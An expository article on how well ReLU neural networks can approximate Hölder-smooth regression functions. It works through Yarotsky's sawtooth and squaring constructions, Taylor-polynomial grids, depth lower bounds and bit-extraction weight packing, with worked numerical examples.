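# How well ReLU networks can approximate Hölder-smooth regression functions, and what this says about trained networks

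## The regression problem, Hölder smoothness and the three sources of error

Regression means learning from examples how an output depends on an input, such as how the price of a house depends on its floor area, age and location. Neural networks are often used to fit such functions. Approximation theory studies the narrower question of how closely the best network of a given size can match a target function of a given smoothness. For networks built from the operation max(x, 0), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), the answer is now nearly complete. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that agree up to constant factors when the weights stay bounded. It is less clear what such bounds imply about a trained network, partly because the word "error" covers several different quantities.

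### The regression model

Rescale the inputs so that they lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The data are $n$ independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ with

$$Y_i = f_0(X_i) + \xi_i .$$

Here $f_0$ is the unknown regression function and $\xi_i$ is noise with mean zero. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, assumes the noise is standard normal and independent of the inputs. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, also assume independence but require only mean zero and finite variance. *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023) instead defines $f_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average output at input $x$, and defines the noise as the difference between the output and this average. Under this definition, the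 equation assumes almost nothing about how the data arose, and the noise may be larger at some inputs than at others.

An estimator is a rule that takes the $n$ pairs and returns a function on the cube. Averaging the outputs of the nearest few data points is one such rule, and training a network is another. The usual yardstick for the returned function $f$ is its risk $R(f) = \mathbb{E}(Y - f(X))^2$, the expected squared error on a fresh pair. Substituting $Y = f_0(X) + \xi$ and multiplying out gives

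$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\xi^2 + \mathbb{E}\,(f_0(X) - f(X))^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero at every input. So no method can get $R(f)$ below the noise variance, which equals $R(f_0)$, and the excess $R(f) - R(f_0)$ is the mean squared distance between $f$ and $f_0$.

### Hölder classes

Samples alone do not determine $f_0$, since a function can take any values between the sampled points. Some assumption has to rule out the most irregular functions, and the classical one is smoothness.

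Fix a number $s > 0$. Let $m$ be the largest integer strictly below $s$, and let $r = s - m$, which lies between 0 (excluded) and 1 (included). A function belongs to the Hölder class of smoothness $s$ with constant $C$ if two conditions hold. Its partial derivatives up to order $m$ exist, are continuous and never exceed $C$ in absolute value. And every derivative $g$ of order exactly $m$ satisfies

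$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le C\,\|x - y\|^{r} \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in the cube.}$$

The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ has no bounded derivative near zero (a shift can move that point anywhere in the cube), so $m = 0$ and the second condition applies to the function itself. Between 0 and $h$ the function changes by $\sqrt{h}$, which the bound $C h^{r}$ allows for $r = 1/2$ but not for any larger $r$ once $h$ is small, so $s = 1/2$. The function $|x|^{1.5}$ does have a derivative, $1.5\sqrt{|x|}$ with the sign of $x$, which behaves like the square root near zero, so $m = 1$, $r = 1/2$ and $s = 1.5$. The constant also matters, because this derivative changes by $3\sqrt{h}$ between $-h$ and $h$, a distance of $2h$, so $C$ must be at least $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.12.

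When $s$ is a whole number, the definition gives $m = s - 1$ and $r = 1$. For $s = 1$, the class consists of Lipschitz functions, whose slope between any two points is at most $C$ in absolute value. It includes $|x|$, which has no derivative at zero. For $s = 2$, the first derivatives must be Lipschitz, but second derivatives need not exist everywhere. Jiao and colleagues and Nagler both follow this convention. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the sum of all the quantities above instead of bounding each one separately, which changes the constant but not $s$.

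### ReLU networks

One unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. A layer is a row of such units that all receive the same inputs. In a fully connected network every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and the output is a last weighted sum without the ReLU:

$$f = T_{L+1} \circ \mathrm{ReLU} \circ T_L \circ \cdots \circ \mathrm{ReLU} \circ T_1 ,$$

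where each $T_i$ is an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a vector of biases. The depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers and the width $N$ is the largest number of units in any of them. (Jiao and colleagues count affine maps, so their depth is larger by one.) If all hidden layers have $N$ units, the number of weights, biases included, is

$$W = (L-1)N^2 + (L + d + 1)N + 1 .$$

With $d = 10$, $N = 100$ and $L = 5$, the network has 41,601 parameters, while the rule of thumb $N^2L$ gives 50,000. Some theorems also cap the absolute value of every weight, and this cap can matter as much as the number of parameters.

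A network with one input and three units is small enough to follow by hand:

$$h(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34).$$

Left of 1/4, all three units output zero. Between 1/4 and 1/2, only the first is active, and the function rises with slope 4 to height 1. At 1/2 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes $4 - 8 = -4$, which brings the function back to zero at 3/4. There the third unit adds 4 to the slope, making it zero from then on. The result is a piecewise linear tent, and the output weights 4, −8 and 4 are the changes in slope at the three kinks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the general recipe for one input, which starts with the leftmost line and adds, for each kink, a ReLU that switches on there, multiplied by the change in slope.

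A ReLU network of any size computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Affine maps and ReLU are both continuous and piecewise linear, and composing such functions gives another one, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) explains. Conversely, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that ReLU networks can exactly compute any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough in every input dimension if the width is unrestricted.

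A finite ReLU network cannot exactly equal a curved function such as $x^2$ on an interval, so the question is how quickly the approximation error shrinks as the network grows. A single hidden layer of $K$ units can connect $K + 1$ equally spaced points on the parabola over $[0,1]$ with straight segments, which gives a maximum error of $1/(4K^2)$, or 0.0025 for ten units. Schmidt-Hieber points out that methods based on piecewise linear approximation typically gain nothing from smoothness beyond $s = 2$. Deep ReLU networks are an exception, which is a large part of their theoretical interest.

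### Two ways to measure a mismatch

The gap of 0.0025 was the largest over all inputs. That is the sup norm, or uniform error:

$$\|f - g\|_\infty = \sup_{x \in [0,1]^d} |f(x) - g(x)| .$$

Regression theory mostly uses a root mean square instead, with inputs drawn from the distribution $P$ that generated the data:

$$\|f - g\|_{L^2(P)} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(f(X) - g(X))^2}, \quad X \sim P .$$

The square of this quantity is the excess risk from before. An average can never exceed a maximum, so a bound in the sup norm is also a bound in $L^2(P)$, whatever $P$ is. But a small $L^2(P)$ error does not guarantee a small uniform error. Changing the tent's output weights to $1/w$, $-2/w$ and $1/w$ and moving its outer kinks inward gives a spike that rises and falls within a distance $w$ of its peak. If an estimator returns $f_0$ plus this spike, its uniform error is 1 however small $w$ is. If $P$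 is uniform on the unit interval, its $L^2(P)$ error is $\sqrt{2w/3}$, which is about 0.026 for $w = 0.001$ and 0.0008 for $w = 10^{-6}$.

The gap between the uniform and $L^2$ norms widens as the input dimension $d$ grows. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, use bumps that are nonzero only on a cube of half-width $1/M$. A bump of height 1 then has an $L^2$ norm of order $M^{-d/2}$, which is around $10^{-5}$ for $d = 10$ and $M = 10$.

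The Hölder assumption limits spikes in $f_0$. For $s \le 1$, a function in the class cannot rise by more than $C w^s$ over a distance $w$. But the error is the difference between $f_0$ and a network, and a network with large enough weights can be arbitrarily steep, so the error can still spike. Milder cases occur in practice. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable and found an average absolute error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

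### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all networks with a given width and depth. Four functions are now in play: the target $f_0$; the network $f_{\mathcal F}$ in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest risk; the network $\hat f$ with the smallest average squared error on the $n$ data points, which statisticians call the least-squares estimator or empirical risk minimizer; and the network $\tilde f$ that the training run in fact returns. (Assume for simplicity that both minima exist.) Adding and subtracting risks gives

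$$R(\tilde f) - R(f_0) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f_0)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimization}} .$$

The first two terms are the classical decomposition. Bottou and Bousquet added the third in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* to account for training that stops short of the minimum. A larger network lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because a richer set of functions can fit the noise in more ways. More data lowers the estimation error and does not change the approximation error. Bottou and Bousquet argue that when computing time is the limiting factor, it can be better to optimize less accurately and use the time saved to process more examples.

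As written, the optimization term can be negative: $\hat f$ may have fitted noise that a less thorough training run left alone. For this reason many theorems measure the optimization error on the training data. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the average squared error of $f$ on the sample, and let $\Delta = \hat R(\tilde f) - \hat R(\hat f)$, which is never negative. (Schmidt-Hieber's version is the expected value of this gap.) The three sources of error then combine in a short argument, which Jiao and colleagues use in their survey. Let $D$ be the largest difference between $R$ and $\hat R$ over all networks in $\mathcal F$, and let $\phi$ be any network in $\mathcal F$. Then

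$$R(\tilde f) \;\le\; \hat R(\tilde f) + D \;=\; \hat R(\hat f) + \Delta + D \;\le\; \hat R(\phi) + \Delta + D \;\le\; R(\phi) + \Delta + 2D .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest training error of any network in the class. Subtracting $R(f_0)$ from both ends leaves the squared $L^2(P)$ error of the trained network on the left, and the squared $L^2(P)$ distance from $\phi$ to $f_0$, plus $\Delta$ and $2D$, on the right. The argument uses $\phi$ only for comparison, so $\phi$ has to exist but nobody has to find it. The bound is small if $\phi$ is close to $f_0$ and both $\Delta$ and $D$ are small. Much of the statistical theory sets $\Delta$ to zero by assuming that training finds an exact minimizer.

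### What an approximation bound asserts

Approximation theorems supply the network $\phi$. Their general form, for a Hölder class $\mathcal H$ and the networks $\mathcal F(N, L)$ of width $N$ and depth $L$, is

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal H}\; \inf_{\phi \in \mathcal F(N,L)} \|f - \phi\|_\infty \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

This means that for every function $f$ in the class, some network of the stated size is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ (or, if no best network exists, within any distance slightly above $\varepsilon$). Nagler's theorem is a bound of this kind, with $\varepsilon$ equal to a constant times $(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$. Because of the supremum, the bound covers the worst case, and the error for particular functions can be far smaller than $\varepsilon$. For example, a network with three units represents the tent function above exactly.

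The order of the two operations matters because it lets the weights depend on $f$, while the width, the depth and the guarantee $\varepsilon$ are fixed before $f$ is chosen. If the order were swapped, a single network would have to be close to every function in the class. This is impossible because the class contains the constant functions $C$ and $-C$, and a network of any size is at least $C$ away from one of them.

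The weights are chosen after $f$, so they may depend on everything about it. Nagler's construction stores information about the derivatives of $f$ at the points of a fine grid. A statistician with noisy samples does not have this information. The inequality does not involve a sample size, noise, the distribution $P$ or a training procedure. In *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) likewise describe the analysis behind their theorem for functions with $s \le 1$ as independent of data samples and learning algorithms.

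A statement about learning has its quantifiers in the opposite order. Berner and colleagues define the best achievable error as the infimum over algorithms of the supremum over target functions, so the algorithm must be fixed first and can use only the values of $f$ at $m$ points. Suppose two functions in the class agree at all of those points but differ elsewhere. The approximation bound provides a good network for each, but a deterministic algorithm receives the same data in both cases and returns the same network. Its error is therefore at least half the distance between the two functions for at least one of them.

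## How a ReLU network imitates local Taylor polynomials

Bounds like Nagler's rest on explicit constructions, which give the weights of a good network for any given target. Many later proofs start from the construction in Yarotsky (2016), *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. On a small cube, a smooth function is close to its Taylor polynomial. A polynomial is a sum of products, and a product is a combination of three squares. A deep ReLU network can compute squares very accurately with few units, so the construction begins with a network for $x^2$.

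### A sawtooth from repeated tents

Stretch the tent function of the previous section over the whole unit interval:

$$\tau(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1 .$$

The output of the two units rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. A third unit would matter only to the right of 1. Because the output stays in $[0,1]$, it can be fed into another copy of the same two units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this property as the reason repeated composition suits a deep network.

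The function $\tau_r$ is the composition of $r$ copies of $\tau$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $\tau(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $\tau(\tau(x))$ traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $\tau(x)$ falls from 1 to 0, so $\tau(\tau(x))$ traces a second tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents in the same way, so $\tau_r$ has $2^{r-1}$ tents and $2^r$ linear pieces, with slopes $2^r$ and $-2^r$.

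This sawtooth comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which uses it to separate deep networks from shallow ones. The paper's counting lemma shows that a ReLU network with one input, $L$ layers and $N$ units per layer has at most $(2N)^L$ linear pieces, a bound with width in the base and depth in the exponent. A single hidden layer of $U$ units has at most $U + 1$ pieces, so it needs at least $2^r - 1$ units to reproduce $\tau_r$. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) presents Telgarsky's stronger 2016 result that small deep networks compute some functions that no shallow network can even approximate without exponentially many units.

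The count of units hides the steep slopes, however. Replace $\tau$ by a flatter tent $a\tau$ with $a \le 1/2$, and the output never gets past the kink at 1/2. Then $r$ copies in a row give $a(2a)^{r-1}\tau$, a single tent that keeps its shape and, for $a < 1/2$, shrinks with every copy. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this example and proves that the sawtooth's advantage from depth disappears if one measures cost by a norm instead of by the number of units. For approximating smooth functions this is less of a problem than it sounds, because the squaring network only needs sawtooths of very small height. (Whether training ever produces sawtooths is a separate question, which belongs with the experiments.)

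### Squaring

Let $f_r$ be the function that equals $x^2$ at the points $0, 1/2^r, 2/2^r, \dots, 1$ and is linear in between. For $r = 0$ there is only one segment, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so $f_0(x) = x$.

Over an interval of length $h$, the straight segment lies above the parabola, and the gap at the midpoint is $h^2/4$. This gap is the same wherever the interval lies, because $x^2$ has constant curvature. Going from $f_{r-1}$ to $f_r$ cuts every interval of length $2^{-(r-1)}$ in half. The function drops by $4^{-r}$ at each new point and stays where it was at each old one. A function that is zero at the old points, $4^{-r}$ at the new ones and linear in between is the sawtooth $\tau_r$ divided by $4^r$. Adding up the corrections gives

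$$f_r(x) = x - \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{\tau_j(x)}{4^j}, \qquad 0 \le f_r(x) - x^2 \le 2^{-2r-2} .$$

For $r = 5$ there are 32 segments, and the largest error is $2^{-12} = 1/4096$, or about 0.00024. At $x = 0.3$, the tents give 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing these by 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1024 and subtracting the results from 0.3 one at a time gives 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375, 0.090625 and finally 0.090234, compared with the true square of 0.09.

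A network for $f_5$ needs 14 units in five hidden layers. The first layer uses two units to produce the first tent, and each later layer uses two for the next tent and one to carry the running total forward. The running total is never negative, so it passes through a ReLU unchanged. A network with a single hidden layer needs 32 units for the same interpolant. Fewer suffice if the segments' endpoints do not have to lie on the parabola, but a single hidden layer still needs at least 22 units to reach an error of 1/4096. For $r = 10$, the error is below one in four million, and the deep network needs 29 units while the one-layer interpolant needs 1,024. Each extra layer of three units divides the error by four, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of units and layers of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Yarotsky notes that Liang and Srikant proved a similar logarithmic bound almost simultaneously,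 for networks that also contain threshold units.

There is a quicker way to see why the same tent works at every scale. The function $F(x) = x - x^2$ satisfies

$$F(x) = \tfrac14\,\tau(x) + \tfrac14\,F(\tau(x)) .$$

For $x \le 1/2$, the right side is $x/2 + 2x(1 - 2x)/4 = x - x^2$, and the other half follows by symmetry. Substituting the equation into itself $r$ times gives the sum above plus a remainder of $4^{-r}F(\tau_r(x))$. Since $F$ never exceeds 1/4, the remainder is at most $2^{-2r-2}$, as before. *Neural Approximation by Function Composition* (2026) studies which functions one can build by reusing a single map in this way. It finds strong restrictions, but only when the same map supplies both the added term and the composition, so they do not limit polynomial approximation by general ReLU networks.

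Schmidt-Hieber modifies the recipe so that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. His $k$-th module is

$$T_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x/2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2^{1-2k}),$$

and stacking the first $k$ of them gives $\tau_k/4^k$ directly. In the example with $a\tau$, the teeth disappeared because the tent became lower while its kink stayed at 1/2. Here the kink moves towards zero as the height shrinks, so the teeth survive.

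### Products and monomials

Three squares make a product. For $u$ and $v$ in $[0,1]$,

$$uv = 2\left[\left(\frac{u+v}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{u}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{v}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Mathematicians call this a polarization identity. Replacing each square with $f_r$ gives an approximate multiplication with error at most $4^{-r}$. It uses three squaring networks side by side, with $9r - 3$ units in total. For $r = 5$, it has 42 units and an error of at most 1/1024. Negative inputs require absolute values, which take a few more units because $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$.

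If $u = 0$, the first and third squares cancel, so the output is exactly zero. The same holds for $v = 0$. Yarotsky's proof depends on this property, which later allows thousands of small networks to run in parallel without their errors accumulating.

To approximate a monomial such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$, the network multiplies $x_1$ by the approximate product of $x_2$ and $x_3$. If each new factor is at most 1 in absolute value, multiplying by it does not enlarge the existing error, and the approximate multiplication adds at most $4^{-r}$. A product of $k$ factors therefore has an error of at most $(k-1)4^{-r}$. Intermediate results can slightly exceed 1, but a small rescaling corrects this. Yarotsky multiplies the factors one after another. Schmidt-Hieber multiplies neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, so eight factors take three rounds instead of seven.

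Wider modules can replace some of the depth. Nagler gives a network of width $(d+6)N$ and depth $4kL$ that computes any monomial of degree at most $k$ on the unit cube with an error of at most $3kN^{-L}$. For $d = 2$, $k = 2$ and $N = 10$, a network of width 80 and depth 24 has an error of at most 0.006, and doubling the depth to 48 lowers this bound to 0.000006.

So the size of the network needed to approximate a fixed polynomial to within error ε grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. A general function in a Hölder class needs a much larger network, because no single polynomial of low degree fits it on the whole cube.

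### Taylor polynomials on a grid

Dividing each side of the cube into $K$ equal parts gives $K^d$ cells and $(K+1)^d$ grid points. At each grid point $a$, we take the Taylor polynomial $P_a$ of $f$ of degree $m$, where $m$ is again the largest integer strictly below $s$.

Taylor's theorem expresses the error $f(x) - P_a(x)$ in terms of how much the derivatives of $f$ of order $m$ change between $a$ and some point on the segment from $a$ to $x$. Let $h$ be the distance from $a$ to $x$. By the Hölder condition, these derivatives change by at most $C h^{s-m}$, and the theorem multiplies this change by terms of size $h^m$. The error is therefore at most of order $h^s$, which is $K^{-s}$ within one cell of $a$.

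The local polynomials do not agree where their regions meet, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one to the next. Yarotsky blends them with a partition of unity, a family of bumps $\phi_a$ that are never negative and add up to 1 at every point. In one dimension, his bump is a trapezoid. It equals 1 up to a distance of $1/(3K)$ from its grid point, then falls linearly and reaches 0 at a distance of $2/(3K)$. Where one trapezoid falls, its neighbour rises by the same amount. In $d$ dimensions, the bump is the product of $d$ trapezoids, one for each coordinate. The blended function is

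$$f_1(x) = \sum_a \phi_a(x)\,P_a(x) .$$

At any $x$, at most $2^d$ bumps are positive, and all belong to nearby grid points. Since the bumps add up to 1, $f_1(x)$ is a weighted average of Taylor polynomials that are all within order $K^{-s}$ of $f(x)$. The error of this average is at most the largest of their errors. Yarotsky's estimate has an extra factor of $2^d$ because he adds the errors of the overlapping bumps instead of averaging them.

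Each term of $f_1$ is a coefficient times a product of $d$ trapezoids and up to $m$ differences of the form $x_i - a_i$. A ReLU network computes each of these factors exactly and multiplies them approximately. If $x$ lies outside the bump around $a$, one of the trapezoids is zero, and the network's output for that term is exactly zero too. So only the few grid points near $x$ contribute multiplication errors, however large the grid is.

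### Counting the weights

Suppose the total error should be at most $\varepsilon$, half from the Taylor polynomials and half from the multiplications. The Taylor part requires $K^{-s}$ to be of order $\varepsilon$, so $K$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/s}$ and the number of cells, $K^d$, is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. Each cell needs a fixed number of products, which depends on $s$ and $d$. Each product takes a number of weights and layers of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. All the products run in parallel, which leads to Yarotsky's theorem:

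$$W \le c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon) + 1), \qquad L \le c\,(\log(1/\varepsilon) + 1),$$

with a constant $c$ that depends on $s$ and $d$. (He proves it for whole-number $s$; Schmidt-Hieber's version covers every $s > 0$.) Solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon \;\text{ of order }\; \left(\frac{\log W}{W}\right)^{s/d},$$

that is, $W^{-s/d}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The power comes entirely from the grid: $W$ weights pay for about $W$ cells, whose side length is then about $W^{-1/d}$, and a Taylor polynomial on a cell of side $h$ has an error of order $h^s$. The neural part of the construction adds only the logarithm.

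### A case in two dimensions

Let $d = 2$, $s = 2$ and $K = 10$, and suppose that $f$ and its first and second derivatives never exceed 1 in absolute value. The grid has 100 cells and 121 points. Each Taylor polynomial is a plane with three coefficients (the value of $f$ and its two slopes), so the network has to store 363 numbers.

A bump extends at most $2/30$ from its grid point in each coordinate, so the Taylor error there is at most $\frac{1}{2}(2/30 + 2/30)^2 \approx 0.0089$. Yarotsky's general formula gives 0.08 for the same case because it allows for wider bumps and adds the errors from four that overlap.

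Each grid point needs three multiplications. One combines the two trapezoids into a bump, and the other two multiply the bump by $x_1 - a_1$ and by $x_2 - a_2$. With $r = 6$, each multiplication has an error of at most 1/4096 and uses 51 units. At most four grid points are active at any input, so the multiplications together add at most 0.0031 to the error, which brings the total to at most 0.012. The 363 multiplications use 18,513 units. A few more units form trapezoids and absolute values or carry inputs forward.

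With $K = 32$ and $r = 8$, the same calculation gives an error of 0.0011 and about 225,000 units. The error is 11 times smaller and the network is 12 times larger, which is close to the predicted growth of $1/\varepsilon$ times a logarithm.

Almost all of these units perform the same arithmetic for every target. In Yarotsky's network, only the output-layer weights depend on $f$, and they are its Taylor coefficients. The network is therefore a linear combination of fixed functions, much like a spline. It reaches the rate $W^{-s/d}$ without adapting its hidden layers to the target, which suggests that the rate can be improved.

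Yarotsky found a small improvement by letting the network's connections depend on $f$. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, ordinary interpolation takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ weights. He interpolates on a coarser grid and corrects each interval with a shape from a small set. The network computes each shape only once, and its connections determine which intervals use that shape. This lowers the number of weights to order $1/(\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon))$ with only four hidden layers. Networks that store many coefficients in a single weight and recover them by bit extraction reduce it much further, as the next section explains.

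### Sparse and fully connected versions

Yarotsky's network consists of thousands of small networks with no connections between them, so if it were written as a fully connected network of the same width, nearly all the weights would be zero.

Schmidt-Hieber keeps the zero weights in the network but counts only the nonzero ones. Let $G$ be the number of grid points. His network has a width of order $G$, so consecutive layers could have about $G^2$ connections, but only about $G$ of them per layer have nonzero weights. All the Taylor polynomials are combinations of the same few monomials in $x$, so the network computes these monomials once, forms every $P_a$ from them, and multiplies each $P_a$ by its bump. The coefficients are therefore weights in the middle of the network. At the end, the network has to multiply its result by a large number. Since every weight is capped at 1, it does this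 by adding up many copies of the result.

Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, use all the connections instead. They divide the cube into $M^d$ coarse cells and each coarse cell into $M^d$ fine ones, which makes $M^{2d}$ fine cells. For $d = 2$ and $M = 10$, there are 100 coarse cells and 10,000 fine ones. We can picture one layer with a unit for each coarse cell and another with a unit for each of the 100 positions inside a coarse cell. These layers have $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ connections between them, one for each fine cell, and the weight on each connection is the value of a derivative of $f$ on that fine cell. For a given input, only the unit for the coarse cell containing it is active. That unit sends its 100 stored values forward, and the next layers keep the one for the input's position inside the coarse cell.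 The remaining layers evaluate the Taylor polynomial.

The fine cells have side length of order $M^{-2}$, so the error is of order $M^{-2s}$. The width is of order $M^d$, the depth is of order $\log M$, and the number of weights $W$ is of order $M^{2d}\log M$. The error is therefore still of order $W^{-s/d}$ up to logarithmic factors, but the fully connected network needs only about the square root of the sparse network's width.

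Kohler and Langer object that Schmidt-Hieber's theorem specifies how many weights are nonzero but not which ones, so an exact least-squares fit would have to search over the positions of the nonzero weights as well as their values. A fully connected network doesn't require a search over positions, and their paper includes a short program that sets one up in standard software. However, unlike Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, theirs does not limit the size of the weights.

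Neither theorem is a guide to how large a network should be in practice. For $d = s = 2$ and $M = 10$, Kohler and Langer's condition on the width comes to 614,400 units, and they say they did not try to reduce the constants. Schmidt-Hieber's constants are just as loose. For the 121 grid points of the example above, with his accuracy parameter set to 20, the theorem gives a network of width 2,904 and depth 58 with an error of at most 0.19. Its sparsity condition allows up to 1.39 billion nonzero weights, but a fully connected network of that width and depth has only 481 million weights, so the condition excludes nothing at this size. The theorems establish how size and error scale, but their constants can be far larger than the same idea requires. By the hand count, 18,513 units are enough for an error of 0.012.

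### Why high smoothness calls for depth

Deep ReLU networks escape the usual limit of piecewise linear methods, $s = 2$, because they can have far more pieces than weights.

For $d = 1$ and $s = 6$, the rate $W^{-s/d}$ gives an error of $10^{-12}$ with 100 weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even for $x^2$, a piecewise linear function needs about 350,000 pieces to be that accurate, and a network with a single hidden layer would need almost as many units. The squaring network reaches this accuracy with 19 tents and 56 units. Its pieces all follow from the same repeated pattern, so they can't be set independently, but a parabola is regular enough for that pattern to fit.

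Yarotsky turns this into a lower bound for networks of fixed depth. Suppose $f$ has continuous second derivatives and is not itself linear. Then there is some line segment along which $f$ is curved, with a second derivative of at least $c > 0$ in absolute value. Rescale the segment to length 1. Along it, a network with $L$ hidden layers and $U$ units has at most $(2U)^L$ linear pieces, so at least one piece has length $\ell \ge (2U)^{-L}$. A straight line cannot follow a curve of that curvature over a length $\ell$ with an error smaller than $c\,\ell^2/16$. Hence

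$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{c}{16}\,(2U)^{-2L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U \;\text{ is at least of order }\; \varepsilon^{-1/(2L)} .$$

(Yarotsky also counts the input and output as layers, so his formula has $L - 2$ in place of $L$.) The bound applies to every such function, including $x^2$, not just to the worst member of a class.

With $L$ hidden layers, the error cannot fall faster than $W^{-2L}$. Reaching the rate $W^{-s/d}$ therefore requires at least $s/(2d)$ hidden layers. For $s = 6$ and $d = 1$, that means three layers. For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, the condition is $L \ge 0.1$, so one hidden layer satisfies it. This argument requires more than one hidden layer only when the smoothness $s$ is more than twice the dimension $d$.

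The depth can also stay fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Yarotsky needs depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because his multiplication modules have a fixed width and become more accurate only with more layers. Nagler's modules have an error of order $N^{-L}$, which falls as the network gets wider. With about $N^2$ cells, up to a logarithmic factor, the Taylor error is about $N^{-2s/d}$, and any fixed $L$ above $2s/d$ keeps the multiplication error below it. The required depth therefore depends on $s$ and $d$ but not on $\varepsilon$.

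## How very deep networks store more information per weight

The construction in the previous section uses about one weight per cell, which gives an error of order $W^{-s/d}$. But a weight is a real number and can hold a long string of digits, so a network can pack the data of many cells into one weight and use many more cells with the same number of weights. It needs extra layers to unpack the data. When the width stays fixed and the depth grows, this method doubles the exponent from $s/d$ to $2s/d$.

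### Many cells in one weight

Suppose a function of one variable has slope at most 1 in absolute value, and we divide the unit interval into 10,000 equal cells. The function then changes by at most 1/10,000 from one grid point to the next. If we round its value at each grid point down to a multiple of 1/10,000, the rounded value moves up one step, moves down one step or stays the same. The changes across a block of 100 cells form a string of 100 symbols with three options each, and a single weight can encode the whole string. A hundred such weights, plus another hundred for the blocks' starting values, describe the function to within 2/10,000 everywhere. If we instead used the 200 weights to store the function's values at 200 grid points and interpolated, the error could reach about 1/400.

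For a given input, the network needs only the string of the block that contains it. One decoder can therefore serve all the blocks, and at fixed width it takes a few layers per symbol. In general, let there be $K^d$ cells in $B$ blocks. The network has about one weight per block and a decoder whose depth is about the number of cells in a block, so up to constants

$$W \approx B + \frac{K^d}{B} .$$

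The sum is smallest when $B = K^{d/2}$, which makes $K^d$ of order $W^2$. The error, of order $K^{-s}$, is then of order $W^{-2s/d}$.

*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proved this for $s \le 1$, using fully connected networks of width $2d + 10$ whose depth grows in proportion to $W$. The construction first interpolates the target on the coarse grid, then encodes only the interpolation error. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) extended the result to every $s > 0$ by encoding Taylor coefficients.

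They also worked out the depth needed for exponents $p$ between $s/d$ and $2s/d$. An error of $W^{-p}$ requires $W^{pd/s}$ cells. If about $W$ weights hold one block each, a block has $W^{pd/s - 1}$ cells, and the depth is of the same order. For $p$ halfway between $s/d$ and $2s/d$, the depth is of order $\sqrt{W}$. For $p$ above $2s/d$, the decoder alone would have more than $W$ weights.

With packing, the weights no longer vary smoothly with the target. Suppose the value of $f$ at some grid point lies just below a multiple of the rounding step. A change of one part in a billion can then alter a symbol, and if that symbol comes first in its string, the weight jumps. Yarotsky points to a 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, which implies that any scheme with an exponent above $s/d$ must have weights that depend discontinuously on $f$. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk suspect that such networks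 would be hard to train by gradient methods. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, add that the theorem concerns the worst case, so a continuous choice of weights might still exist for most functions that arise in practice.

### Reading the digits

The decoder uses bit extraction, a technique from a 1998 paper by Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir. Suppose a weight holds the binary digits $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_m$ as the number $\theta = \sum_k b_k 2^{-k}$. The first digit is 1 if $\theta \ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. The number $2\theta - b_1$ holds the remaining digits in the same form, so the network can repeat the step until it reaches the required digit.

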